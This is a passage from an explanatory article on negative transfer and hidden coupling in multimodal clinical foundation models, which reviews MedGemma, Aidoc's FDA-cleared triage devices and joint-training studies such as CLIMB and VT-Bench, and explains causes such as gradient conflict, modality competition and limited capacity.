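# Negative transfer and hidden coupling in multimodal clinical foundation models

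## What are negative transfer and hidden coupling?

A multimodal clinical foundation model is a single neural network that takes in several kinds of medical data, such as X-rays, CT volumes, pathology slides and laboratory reports, and serves many clinical tasks. Its developers train it on broad data and then adapt it to particular tasks. Older medical software mostly handled these tasks separately. In *How the CARE™ Foundation Model Will Redefine Clinical AI*, Reut Yalon, chief product officer of the radiology software company Aidoc, explains that the company used to build a separate algorithm for every disease, and each took one to two years. With a foundation model, a company can reuse the same parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for many diseases.

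Sharing parameters also creates two related problems. Negative transfer occurs when adding other data, other tasks or another modality (a kind of input, such as CT) to the training makes a model worse at a task. Hidden coupling is a dependence between a model's functions, usually through shared parts, that neither the specification nor the tests reveal. Because of such a dependence, a team that updates a model to handle pathology slides better might also change its answers on chest X-rays and never check them.

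The term "foundation model" is loosely defined. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) requires pretraining broad enough for the model to be reused across several tasks, so size alone is not enough. *Vision Foundation Models in Radiology* (Vergara-Richart, Rafael-Palou and colleagues, 2026) found that radiology papers define the term inconsistently. That review excluded models that also take in text. Of its 67 studies, 39 used a single imaging modality and 26 combined several.

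### How a multimodal model is built

Textbook diagrams of a multimodal clinical model show four parts. An encoder for each modality converts the raw input, such as an X-ray, into vectors, which are lists of numbers that summarise its content. A fusion step combines the vectors from all the encoders. A shared trunk, which makes up most of the network, processes the combined vectors. A separate output layer for each task then turns the result into a diagnosis, a measurement or the outline of an organ.

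Real models often merge some of these parts. MedGemma 1.5, a Google model with openly available weights, uses one image encoder of 400 million parameters for every type of image. According to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), the encoder accepts only two-dimensional colour images, which the developers scale to 896 by 896 pixels. A CT or MRI volume therefore enters as a stack of up to 85 slices, and a pathology slide as up to 126 patches. Each image becomes 256 tokens, the units that a language model processes, and these join the tokens of the clinical text in one sequence. A language decoder based on Google's Gemma 3 processes the sequence and writes the answer, so it serves as the fusion step, trunk and output layer. The same parameters produce CT classifications, the coordinates of boxes around parts of a chest X-ray and answers about a patient's records, all as text.

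Google does not intend MedGemma for deployment without further clinical fine-tuning, meaning more training on narrower data. Phuntsho and colleagues distinguish training only a layer on top of a frozen pretrained model from updating a small set of parameters (often a newly added set, called an adapter), a larger part of the original model, or all of it. They found no consistent ranking among these approaches across 473 studies with controlled comparisons. But the choice determines how much of the model all its uses share.

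### Negative transfer as a difference

For a task *t*, compare a model trained on *t* together with other tasks and a matched model trained on *t* alone:

Δ(*t*) = *P*(*t*, joint) − *P*(*t*, alone)

Here *P* is any performance measure where higher is better, and negative transfer means that Δ(*t*) is below zero. The right comparator for measuring the effect of a single addition, such as CT, is a model trained on everything except CT.

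Four measures recur in clinical studies. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and actual risk. If a well-calibrated model assigns a group of patients a 20% risk, about 20% of them have the condition.

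Sensitivity and specificity can change while AUC stays the same, as the clearance record for a CT triage product from Aidoc shows (FDA, 2026). The FDA, or Food and Drug Administration, regulates medical devices in the United States. Aidoc tested the software for appendicitis on 280 cases, of which 141 were positive. Sensitivity was 97.9%, specificity 97.8% and AUC 0.995. At a more cautious threshold, sensitivity rose to 99.3% and specificity fell to 88.5%, but the AUC was the same because it depends only on the order of the scores. If joint training lowered every score but kept the order, the AUC would not change, yet a hospital that kept its old threshold could miss more cases. A calibration check would catch the shift, but researchers seldom publish one. Phuntsho and colleagues found evidence on calibration or uncertainty in 10 of 705 studies.

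Most of the difficulty is in measuring *P*(*t*, alone), because the comparator has to match the joint model in everything except the added training. Suppose a team trains one model on 50,000 chest X-rays, and another on 20,000 of those X-rays plus 30,000 CT scans. If the second model does worse on X-rays, the missing X-rays may explain it, and the CT scans may have had no effect or even helped. The models also have to be the same size, because tasks can compete for a network's capacity. A joint model ten times larger than its comparator may do better on every task and still do worse than a single-task model of its own size.

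Unequal tuning is harder to spot in a published paper. If engineers spend months tuning a new joint model but run the single-task baseline only once, with default settings, they make joint training look better than it is and can hide a real loss. Two released versions of a model usually aren't a matched pair either. Google changed the training data, the teacher models and the test prompts between MedGemma 1 and MedGemma 1.5, so a lower score on some test cannot show that adding CT caused the drop.

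The definition can be narrowed to one condition *c* and one subgroup *g*, a part of the patient population defined by a trait such as age, hospital or scanner. Both terms in the difference then cover only that condition and those patients, which gives Δ(*t*, *g*, *c*). It can be negative while the overall difference is positive. For example, if joint training raises sensitivity for pneumonia by one percentage point in nine-tenths of the patients who have it and lowers it by five points in the rest, overall sensitivity rises by 0.4 points. Averaging over diseases can hide a loss in the same way. Google's score for MedGemma 1.5 on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, is an average over five conditions, so a drop in one could be offset by gains in the other four.

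### Forgetting and drift

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an earlier ability when developers train a model on something new. Negative transfer can occur even if developers train the model only once, on everything together, and it was never any better at the task.

Data drift happens without any further training. A hospital buys a new scanner or starts seeing a different mix of patients, and the inputs shift away from the training data. Performance falls even though the model's parameters haven't changed.

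Saved test cases help distinguish drift from forgetting. With drift alone, a model scores the same as before on the old cases but worse on this month's, whereas a model that has forgotten something scores worse on the old cases too. These comparisons don't reveal negative transfer, because the score may have been too low from the start. Detecting it requires training the comparator, which can be expensive for a large model.

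### Hidden coupling

Software engineers normally contain the effects of a change by dividing a program into modules with fixed interfaces. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues at Google argued that machine learning erodes those boundaries, so that "changing anything changes everything". In their example, if the distribution of one input feature shifts, retraining the model may change the weights on all the others. The paper predates foundation models, but its point applies more strongly when a single network serves many clinical functions.

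Some dependences in MedGemma 1.5 are visible because Google documented them. CT scanners measure density in Hounsfield units, on a scale too fine for an encoder that handles 256 levels of brightness per colour. Google's engineers therefore put three versions of each slice in the red, green and blue channels. The blue version covers only 0 to 80 units, a range they chose to bring out subtle contrast in brain tissue, fresh bleeding inside the skull and calcified blood vessels. Moving this range to make bleeding clearer would also change how calcified vessels look elsewhere in the body.

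A second dependence comes from the limit on input length. In training and evaluation, 85 CT slices used 21,760 of about 32,000 available tokens, and the request and radiology report had to fit in the rest. Pathology slides have shorter captions, which left room for 126 images. Under the same limit, longer CT reports would require fewer slices.

Anyone can check these dependences because they are written down. In the decoder, however, no record shows which parameters serve X-rays and which serve laboratory reports, and many may serve both. If an update adds δ to the shared parameters θ, every function that uses θ now runs on θ + δ. Some functions' outputs will barely change, but others may change a good deal, and in a network of this size developers have to run tests to find out which.

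Through coupling, an update can improve or worsen an untargeted function, meaning a task, modality or patient group that the developers did not mean to change. A team can reveal negative transfer by training the comparator and publishing the difference. Patients are most at risk when sharing has caused a loss on a function that nobody tested.

### One model under many devices

The legal boundary of a medical device need not match the boundary of the shared parameters. Regulators authorise a device, which is a product with an intended use ("intended purpose" in UK and EU law), rather than the underlying model. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the page that introduces its public list, describes a review of whether the studies suit the device's technological characteristics as well as its intended use. But the evidence and the authorisation both apply to the product,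 as does a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a list of future changes that the regulator authorises along with the device.

Aidoc's CT triage product is a clear example. The FDA cleared it on 7 January 2026 through the 510(k) route, which requires a manufacturer to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The clearance covers the flagging of 11 suspected findings, from diverticulitis to pelvic fracture, on body CT scans of adults. Aidoc tested each finding separately on 280 cases. In its summary for the FDA, the company describes a locked algorithm fine-tuned from a foundation model, and in its announcement it attributes all 11 findings to a single foundation model. The product takes only CT scans as input, so it is not fully multimodal, though Yalon expects later models to use clinical notes and laboratory values as well.

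Regulatory documents can also omit a shared base model. Aidoc used its own triage software for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, as its point of comparison. The FDA (2025) had cleared that software the previous May, and the comparison table for that clearance called it an "artificial intelligence algorithm with database of images". Seven months later, Aidoc described the same product as fine-tuned from a foundation model. In March 2026, the FDA (2026) cleared another Aidoc product for four findings, including pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and Aidoc again said it had started from a foundation model.

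That makes three devices and 16 findings. Aidoc does not state in these summaries whether all three share one base, and Yalon speaks of a generic model for each modality and anatomy. The company also does not state how much of the network the devices still share after fine-tuning, which matters a great deal for coupling. If each device has its own fine-tuned copy, Aidoc can change one without changing the others, and only a new base would affect all three. Within the 11-finding product, which Aidoc says has one "multi-triage module", a change made for appendicitis detection seems more likely to affect kidney injury detection.

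Devices in different jurisdictions can also share one base model. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), a company announcement carried by Imaging Technology News, reports FDA clearance for software that marks four categories of abnormality on chest X-rays. According to DeepHealth, the same underlying model is already used in its European product, which analyses more than 2.8 million examinations a year under a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. A new version of that model could therefore raise regulatory questions in both the US and the EU.

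Nobody has a reliable count of such devices. The regulatory consultancy Innolitics found the words "foundation model" in only two 510(k) summaries as of 1 May 2026, both of them Aidoc's (*Foundation Models in AI SaMD*, 2026). It listed 12 more devices based on technical descriptions, research papers and press releases, but part of that list is guesswork. It includes a prostate pathology product that, as Innolitics itself notes, runs on an older design. The FDA has said it will explore ways to tag devices that contain foundation models. Companies such as HOPPR have begun to offer their foundation models to other manufacturers as a platform, so two products from different makers may share a base model without their public summaries showing it.

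## How often does adding a modality or task make a clinical model worse?

Nobody has counted how often negative transfer occurs across clinical models. Published comparisons use different data, model sizes and training methods, so a pooled rate would mean little. Four recent works give at least a partial answer. The one with the most closely matched comparison tested joint against separate training on 23 sets of medical images. Joint training raised the score on 12 and lowered it on 11. Most of the losses were small, while several gains were large, mainly where the separately trained model had barely learned its task.

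### Images combined with patient tables

Doctors often read an image alongside structured data such as age, blood pressure and laboratory values. *VT-Bench* (Jia, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models benefit from doing the same, using 11 datasets in which the model makes one prediction from an image and a row of a table. Six datasets are medical, and the other five cover pets, cars, photographs of faces and anime. On each dataset, the study tested five models that take only the image or only the table, seven that combine the two, and two general vision-language models fine-tuned for the task.

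The table below gives the best result of each kind on the medical datasets. The last two rows use root-mean-square error, so lower is better.

| Medical task | Best model with one input | Best model with both inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 57.4% accuracy (image) | 50.3% accuracy |
| Skin disease | 83.9% accuracy (table) | 75.2% accuracy |
| Heart attack | 96.4% accuracy (image) | 85.3% accuracy |
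| Pneumonia | 71.9% accuracy (image) | 72.4% accuracy |
| Length of hospital stay | error of 14.06 (table) | error of 18.06 |
| Respiratory rate | error of 4.19 (image) | error of 9.04 |

A model with both inputs performed best only on pneumonia, by half a percentage point. Outside medicine, at least one combined model beat every single-input model on four of the five datasets.

The multimodal models' poor results on these medical tasks may not come from combining modalities, because the comparison also varies the type of model. On the heart attack data, a vision transformer that saw only the image reached 96.4%, while ResNet-50, an older type of image network, reached 67.0% on the same images. Six of the seven purpose-built combined models scored between 64.7% and 72.8%, close to ResNet-50. Respiratory rate shows the same pattern. ResNet-50 alone had an error of 9.10, and six of the seven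 combined models had errors between 9.04 and 9.66. The choice of image network could therefore explain most of the gap on these two tasks, and adding the table may have done no harm. On skin disease and length of stay, the best model was LightGBM, which uses decision trees and reads only the table, so those comparisons are also between different kinds of model.

Jia and colleagues ran a second test on six models they had already trained on both inputs. Without retraining, they replaced the model's internal summary of one input with the training-set average, which carries no information about the patient. If the error fell, that input had been hurting the prediction. Across the six medical datasets, blanking at least one input reduced the error in 11 of the 36 pairings of model and dataset, compared with 6 of the 30 non-medical pairings. In six of the 11 medical cases, blanking either input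 reduced the error.

Respiratory rate was the worst case, with four of the six models affected. When Jia and colleagues blanked both inputs on that dataset, the average error rose to 19.24, far above the error with either input or both. Evidently, each input carried useful information, but the models combined the two badly.

The paper calls this negative transfer, but a model with a blanked table is not the same as one trained without tables. The length-of-stay results show that this difference can matter a lot. Blanking an input did not reduce the error of any of the six models, so all six appeared to benefit from both inputs. But LightGBM, using only the table, outperformed all six.

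### Many imaging tasks in one network

A closer match to the definition comes from Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CLIMB*, a collection of 44 public clinical datasets. They trained an image network called ConvNeXtv2 on all the imaging tasks together, from chest X-rays and mammograms to photographs of the retina. They then trained the same architecture on each dataset separately. For 23 datasets they report an AUC under both conditions, and subtracting one from the other gives the 12 rises and 11 falls. These are the four largest of each:

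| Task (dataset) | AUC, trained separately | AUC, trained jointly | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 on ultrasound (COVID-US) | 0.500 | 0.825 | +0.325 |
| COVID-19 on ultrasound (COVID-BLUES) | 0.528 | 0.732 | +0.204 |
| Brain tumour on MRI (Brain MRI) | 0.773 | 0.959 | +0.185 |
| Breast lesions on ultrasound (BUSI) | 0.637 | 0.765 | +0.128 |
| Diabetic eye disease (Jichi) | 0.899 | 0.857 | −0.043 |
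| Skin cancer (ISIC 2020) | 0.894 | 0.853 | −0.041 |
| Tissue types in pathology images (BCSS) | 0.843 | 0.810 | −0.033 |
| Blood clots in the lung on CT (RSPECT) | 0.968 | 0.940 | −0.028 |

The other seven falls were below 0.02. They occurred on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, lung nodules and brain bleeds on CT, mammograms, a second skin dataset, a second retinal dataset, and a set of lung and colon tissue images on which both models were almost perfect. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Across all 23 datasets, the mean change was a gain of 0.048, but a few very large gains pull up the mean, and the median gain was only 0.011.

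The largest gain, which the paper gives as 32.54%, came from comparing joint training with a COVID-US model that had learned nothing. That separately trained model had an AUC of 0.500, no better than chance, and was right on only 16% of its test cases. Similarly, the AUC on heart recordings from the state of Georgia rose from 0.474, slightly below chance, to 0.704. On a kidney tumour dataset, one of the 12 where performance rose, the AUC went from 0.324 to 0.411, so both models ranked patients worse than chance would.

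Short training may explain part of the gain. Dai and colleagues ran their image experiments for five epochs (passes through the training data) and counted only 1,633 publicly available ultrasound samples. If the five-epoch limit applied to the separate models too, a network trained only on one small ultrasound dataset had very few chances to adjust its parameters, while the joint network could also learn from many thousands of other images. Longer training might have narrowed the gap. The gain could still be useful to a team with little data, but 0.325 is a poor guide to what joint training adds to a competent model.

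The joint and separate models could behave very differently even when their AUCs were similar. On MIMIC-CXR, the AUC was 0.804 for the separate model and 0.800 for the joint model. But at the study's fixed threshold of 0.5, average sensitivity over 14 findings fell from 81% with the separate model to 24% with the joint model, and specificity rose from 65% to 95%. This shift could occur if the two training runs weighted rare findings differently, and a new threshold might undo much of it. Without a new threshold, the joint model would miss most of the findings that the separate model caught.

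In the same paper, Dai and colleagues compared their jointly trained image classifier, ConvNeXtv2, with LLaVA-Med, a multimodal language model that answers questions about medical images in text. After they fine-tuned LLaVA-Med on a question-and-answer version of their data, its accuracy averaged 55.5%, against 87.7% for the classifier. The scoring probably exaggerates this gap. LLaVA-Med got credit for a chest X-ray only if it named exactly the right set of findings, which it did 0.1% of the time on MIMIC-CXR. The classifier's 87% on the same dataset looks like an average over separate findings. The gap is still large on a fairer comparison, the yes-or-no question of whether an MRI shows a brain tumour, where LLaVA-Med scored 66.7% and the classifier 94.1%. But the two models differ in both architecture and training history, so the result cannot show that adding language made a model worse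 at reading images.

### Several MRI sequences of one brain

A routine brain MRI consists of several sequences, which are scans with settings chosen to bring out different features. T1-weighted images show anatomy well, T2-weighted images highlight fluid, and FLAIR images suppress the signal from free fluid so that swelling and lesions stand out. In *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) treated these three sequences as separate modalities. They pretrained a model called Neuro-JEPA on 1.55 million scans and then tested whether a pair of sequences outperformed a single one.

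Many patient records are incomplete, so a model that receives two sequences per patient often has fewer patients to learn from. Huang and colleagues therefore retrained the single-sequence models on only those patients who had all the sequences. At Massachusetts General Hospital they tested 15 findings, including multiple sclerosis and glioblastoma, with two pairs of sequences each. They report gains on "nearly all" of these tasks, so a few did not gain, and they plot the difference for each task. The average AUC was 0.763 for pairs and 0.741 for single sequences. The single-sequence average covers all three sequences, including the weaker ones, so the gap overstates the advantage of pairs over the best single sequence.

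The selection method also favours the pairs. For each task, the pair's score is the best from five ways of combining the sequences. If all five were exactly as good as two single-sequence models, and each measured AUC varied independently by about 0.01 by chance, the best of the five would still beat the best of the two by about 0.006 on average. The real scores are probably correlated, which would shrink this effect, but gains of a few thousandths still deserve little weight.

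The experiment tests whether a second scan helps with a given patient. It doesn't show whether sharing parameters across sequences helped or hurt, because the single-sequence models started from the same jointly pretrained network. The authors conclude that joint pretraining also improved the model's handling of single sequences. Testing that requires a comparison with a model pretrained on one sequence alone. Their ablations (experiments that change one part of the design at a time) vary the masking, model size, amount of data and several other choices, but none includes this comparison.

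Two other experiments in the paper are more directly relevant to negative transfer. In one, Huang and colleagues compared four foundation models with a simple convolutional network trained from scratch for each task. Over 41 combinations of task and sequence, Neuro-JEPA beat the simple network by an average of 3.7 AUC points. The other three foundation models had no consistent advantage over it, despite their broad pretraining and adaptation.

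The other experiment is a properly matched comparison in which adding data made the model worse. The authors had removed about 5% of their scans for poor quality, such as severe noise or missing brain tissue. To test this decision, they added 25,000 of the removed scans to a 30% subset of the pretraining data and trained the model again. Average performance on the hospital tasks fell. Only the added data had changed, and it came from the same modalities and the same health system.

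### Medical text after the addition of images

Google released two versions of its 27-billion-parameter MedGemma model, one for text only and one that also reads images. An appendix to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) compares their accuracy on six sets of written medical questions:

| Test | Questions | Text-only version | Multimodal version | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 87.7% | 85.3% | −2.4 |
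| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 74.2% | 70.2% | −4.0 |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 76.8% | 77.2% | +0.4 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 3,685 | 87.0% | 86.2% | −0.8 |
| MedXpertQA, text questions | 2,450 | 25.7% | 23.7% | −2.0 |
| AfriMed-QA | 25 | 84.0% | 72.0% | −12.0 |

The multimodal version did worse on five of the six benchmarks. The largest fall was 12 percentage points on AfriMed-QA, which draws on medical questions from across Africa. It is also the least informative, because Google used only 25 multiple-choice questions. The text-only version answered 21 correctly and the multimodal version 18, a difference that could easily be luck. The fall on MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, was only 4 percentage points, but that amounts to about 167 questions, too many to put down to the choice of questions.

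The text-only and multimodal versions do seem to differ on medical text, but it is much less certain that images caused the difference. Google describes the multimodal version's results as preliminary, and the two versions were trained differently. The text-only version received only the final stage, in which a model learns from a larger model's answers and then from rewards for good answers. The multimodal version was first pretrained further on a mixture of general data and medical images, with the images given a weight of 10%, and its final stage also included images. Google also gave it two extra datasets, one of questions about electronic health records and one that links parts of a chest X-ray to anatomical names.

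The multimodal version's clearest advantage over the text-only version was on a test of questions about patients' records, where it scored 90.5% against 86.3%. The health record data probably explain this, because only the multimodal version had been trained on that kind of question.

The two versions may also have been tested differently. The main part of the *MedGemma Technical Report* labels the same text-only scores "with test-time scaling", which means using extra computation on each answer. The table that compares the two versions doesn't use this label for either. If only the text-only version used test-time scaling, some of its lead is not due to training.

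Even the name "text-only" can mislead, because Google built both versions on Gemma 3, a general model that already accepts images. The report includes Gemma 3's own scores on chest X-rays. The two versions therefore differ in how much they were trained on images, and the comparison includes no model trained without any images. The report also lacks a matched comparator, which would be the multimodal version trained without the medical images.

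### Why some studies find losses and others find gains

The choice of comparator can reverse a result without any change to the joint model. On PAD-UFES-20, a Brazilian dataset of skin lesions, *CLIMB* reports an AUC of 0.907 for the jointly trained network and 0.811 for a matched network trained separately. It also lists the best published result from a model specialised for that dataset, which is slightly higher than the joint network's at 0.920. A hospital choosing software will care more about the comparison with the specialised model, but only the comparison with the matched network measures the effect of sharing. *VT-Bench* reports the kind a hospital would care about, using the best single-input model as the standard, and this partly explains why its medical results are so negative.

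In *CLIMB*, the largest gains tended to be on small datasets, while performance on large ones tended to stay level or fall slightly. Within skin imaging, performance improved on PAD-UFES-20, which has roughly 2,000 images, and fell on ISIC 2020, which has about 33,000. A small dataset may have too few images for a network to learn basic visual features, so learning them from other tasks helps. A large dataset would benefit less from this, and the tasks must still share the network's capacity. There are exceptions, such as a small lung nodule dataset on which performance fell slightly, and none of these studies varied the size of one dataset while holding the rest fixed.

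Task similarity seems to explain only some of these results. The brain MRI results fit the idea that related tasks help each other, since the three sequences show the same anatomy. The poor results for images with tables, which have little structure in common, are consistent with interference between unrelated tasks, for instance when they pull the shared parameters in opposite directions. The retinal datasets in *CLIMB* fit less well. All three involve grading diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, but joint training raised the score on one and lowered it on the other two. The dataset with the largest loss, Jichi, uses a different grading scale from the others, so tasks that look almost identical to a doctor may still require incompatible outputs from a network.

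When several inputs are available for each patient, how a model combines them can matter more than whether it combines them. Dai and colleagues compared three methods of combining images, text and heart recordings to predict death in hospital. The AUC was 0.961 when a small network processed the joined outputs of the three encoders, but 0.796 with cross-attention, which weights parts of the other inputs by their relevance to the text. For predicting length of stay, cross-attention was the best of the three. A team that tried only one method could therefore report success or failure on the same data, depending on the method it chose.

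Researchers also have reasons to emphasise gains, especially when introducing a model or a training collection. Dai and colleagues describe "substantial and consistent improvements" from joint training, and their abstract gives the largest gains but no losses, even though scores fell on almost half of the datasets. They do plot the change for each dataset and print the scores in full. Researchers introducing a benchmark such as *VT-Bench* can have the opposite incentive, because a benchmark is more useful if current models do poorly on it.

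None of the four works measures publication bias, and its size is unknown. A team that sees performance fall during development can change the training data mix until it recovers, or remove the affected task from the model. Either may be good engineering, but the loss then goes unpublished, so a count based on published results will be too low.

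## Why does joint training make some tasks worse?

Training repeatedly compares a network's answers with the correct ones, computes a loss (a number that falls as the answers get better) and adjusts the parameters slightly to lower it. In joint training, each task has its own loss, but the adjustments are made to lower a weighted sum of them all. An adjustment that lowers the sum can still raise the loss of one task.

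Researchers have proposed several causes. Two tasks may need opposite changes to the same parameters, which is called gradient conflict. One modality may be so easy to learn that the network learns little from the others. The network may be too small for all its tasks. The training labels may mean different things in different hospitals. Most of the evidence comes from outside medicine. Gradient conflict is the best-studied of these causes, but it predicts accuracy on new data poorly.

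### Conflicting gradients

The gradient of a loss lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. To lower the loss, the software moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. If task A has gradient g_A and the step size is η, the parameters change by −η g_A. Task B uses the same parameters, so its loss changes too, by about

−η g_A · g_B

The dot product g_A · g_B is the sum of the products of matching entries in the gradients for tasks A and B. A step for A also lowers B's loss if the dot product is positive, but raises it if the dot product is negative, in which case the gradients conflict. This is accurate only for small steps, because the gradients change as the parameters move.

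Take a network with two parameters, where g_A = (2, 1), g_B = (−1, 1) and η = 0.1. The dot product is −2 + 1 = −1, so the gradients conflict. What happens to each task depends on how the engineers weight them:

| Weight on A | Weight on B | Combined gradient | Change in A's loss | Change in B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | (2, 1) | −0.50 | +0.10 |
| 90% | 10% | (1.7, 1) | −0.44 | +0.07 |
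| 50% | 50% | (0.5, 1) | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| 10% | 90% | (−0.7, 1) | +0.04 | −0.17 |

Weighting tasks A and B equally helps both, even though their gradients conflict. B gets worse only when A has more than two-thirds of the weight, and A gets worse only when it has less than one-sixth.

Such weights can arise without anyone choosing them. If engineers draw training examples at random from a pool with nine X-rays for every CT scan, the X-rays get about 90% of the weight. Common diseases can outweigh rare ones in the same way. Gradient lengths also matter, since doubling g_A has the same effect on the direction of the step as doubling A's weight. *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary* (2026) warns that when one task's gradient dominates, other tasks may stagnate or regress.

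### Conflict between kinds of medical image

An X-ray shows how much radiation passes through the body, an ultrasound image is built from echoes, and a pathology slide shows stained tissue under a microscope. *Learning Emergent Modular Representations in Multi-modality Medical Vision Foundation Models* (He, You and Li, 2026) argues that such different images produce conflicting gradients. According to the paper, a network trained on all of them most easily learns what tells the modalities apart, such as noise patterns, and learns less about anatomy and disease. The paper supports this with a theorem, but the proof is only a sketch and assumes much of what is in dispute, namely that features specific to one modality are easier to learn.

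The experimental evidence from He and colleagues is indirect, because it consists of test scores rather than measured gradients. They collected 4.97 million images from ten modalities, trained a standard vision transformer to fill in hidden parts of each image, and then fine-tuned it on 26 medical tasks. It averaged 73.1 out of 100. The same kind of network, trained by the same method on 1.28 million ordinary photographs, averaged 73.3.

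The averages hide large differences between types of scan. On PET, the medically trained network scored 35.8 and the one trained on photographs scored 19.5. On MRI, the medically trained network did worse, scoring 65.1 against 73.0, even though MRI made up the largest share of its training images. Interference between modalities could explain this result, but He and colleagues did not train a network on MRI alone, so the cause could also be the quality of the MRI data or the length of training.

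Their own design, Director-Experts, sends each image to a few specialised groups of parameters and keeps a shared part that aligns them. Trained on the same images, it averaged 78.4. In a test on two tasks, adding only the specialised groups raised the score for pneumonia on chest X-rays from 86.1 to 88.4, but the score for outlining cell nuclei in pathology images rose only from 78.4 to 78.5. If conflicting gradients had been the main problem for pathology, separating the parameters should have helped more. He and colleagues suggest that the groups failed to specialise without the shared part. Adding it raised the pathology score to 81.1. The pathology test set had only 20 images, so both interpretations are uncertain.

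*Multimodal, Multi-Disease Medical Imaging Foundation Model (MerMED-FM)* (2025) suggests nearly the opposite cause, warning that features which look similar across modalities "can confuse learning and dilute performance". Both explanations could be true of different features, but this one also has no measurement to support it.

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation*, measured gradients in models that write chest X-ray reports while also training on clinical tasks such as disease classification. The gradients for report writing and for the clinical tasks had a negative dot product 53.8% of the time, which Zhang and colleagues take as confirmation of an "intrinsic conflict". However, two unrelated gradients in a large network would have a negative dot product about half the time, and 53.8% is barely above that. How strongly the gradients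 oppose each other also matters more than how often they do.

The clearest comparison of images with text comes from outside medicine. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained AI agents to act in simulated environments, each with one version that showed the agent images and another that described the same situation in text. For each version, the study compared agents trained on a single environment with one agent trained on the whole mixture. Mixing lowered the average score from 70.4 to 69.5 with text (a relative drop of 1.3%) and from 48.4 to 43.2 with images (10.7%).

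Each environment had the same rules in both versions, so incompatible rules cannot explain the larger drop in the image version. Zhu and colleagues also found that gradient similarities between environments were more strongly negative in that version. But the image version was much harder to begin with, and many of the agents' errors came from misreading the picture. The larger drop may therefore partly reflect the small model's existing difficulty reading images.

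### Modality competition

A model can also underuse one of its inputs even when its tasks don't conflict. Suppose a model predicts a disease from an X-ray and a series of vital signs. One encoder turns the X-ray into a score, another does the same for the vital signs, and the model converts the sum into a probability *p* that the patient has the disease. With the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, the training signal that reaches each encoder is proportional to *p* − *y*, where *y* is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not.

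At the start of training, *p* is about 0.5, so for a patient with the disease both encoders receive a signal of size 0.5. Suppose the X-ray encoder learns quickly and gives this patient a score of 4. The probability rises to 98%, and the signal shrinks to 0.018, about one twenty-eighth of what it was. The vital-signs encoder now receives almost no correction, even though it has learned nothing. The harm becomes visible only when a patient's X-ray is ambiguous.

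In *MIND*, Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout (2025) trace the idea through three earlier papers. Wang and colleagues (2020) found that modalities overfit at different rates. The network starts to memorise its training examples sooner for one input than for another, so no single stopping point suits all the inputs. Wu and colleagues (2022) found that networks rely mainly on the modality they learn fastest, a tendency called greedy learning. Huang and colleagues (2022) described modalities as competing during joint training, with the network learning some of them well while the rest contribute very little.

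Clinical data can make negative transfer harder to diagnose. Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout predicted patients' conditions from chest X-rays and hospital records. They had 124,671 X-rays for training, but only 7,728 examples with both an X-ray and a record. A combined model trained only on examples with both could easily do worse just because it has less training data.

One remedy that follows directly from the formula is to give each encoder its own loss, so that it keeps learning after the combined prediction is right. Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout did this in a method that also trains the encoders to imitate ensembles of single-modality models. The full method improved results on all five tasks they tried, three of them non-medical. Because it changes several things at once, the improvement is only weak evidence that competition had been the problem.

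Competition also cannot explain every failure of combined models. Removing an input that a network ignores should change its predictions very little, but in *VT-Bench*, blanking an input sometimes improved them. Gao, Cao and colleagues treat dominance by one modality and opposing gradients as linked problems in *Reconcile Gradient Modulation for Harmony Multimodal Learning*, and a real model may well have both.

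### Limited capacity

A network may lack the capacity for everything its tasks require. In the simplest case, the shared part of a network passes a single number to two tasks. Task A has to predict a measurement *x*, and task B an unrelated measurement *z* with the same spread. The shared number can be any mixture of the two, *x* cos φ + *z* sin φ. It can explain a share cos²φ of the variation in *x* and a share sin²φ of the variation in *z*. These shares always add up to one, so no change to the weights can improve one task without making the other worse by the same amount. If the shared part passes on two numbers, both measurements can be predicted perfectly.

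Real networks pass on thousands of numbers but serve tasks that need many of them. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tested the effect of size on models that translate English into French and Chinese, which they chose because the two languages are very different and likely to interfere with each other. For each model size, they varied the share of French in the training data and measured how well the model translated into each language. Making the network up to four times deeper, which raised it from 120 million to 187 million parameters, improved the trade-off between the two languages whatever balance an engineer preferred.

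Capacity may also partly explain the Director-Experts result, because its specialised groups give the network more parameters than the standard one. He and colleagues fine-tuned only the shared part, which has the same structure as the standard network. It scored 85.6 on pneumonia and 77.3 on cell nuclei, slightly below the 86.1 and 78.4 of the standard network trained on the same images, so the advantage came from the specialised groups. Those groups gave no consistent benefit when He and colleagues trained them from scratch on a single task, so extra size during fine-tuning does not explain the advantage. Extra capacity during joint pretraining still could. Testing this would require pretraining a standard network with the same total number of parameters.

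Repeating the *CLIMB* comparison with a larger network would help show whether too little capacity caused its losses. However, Wang's finding on overfitting suggests that a larger multimodal network will more readily memorise a small set of patients.

### Labels that mean different things

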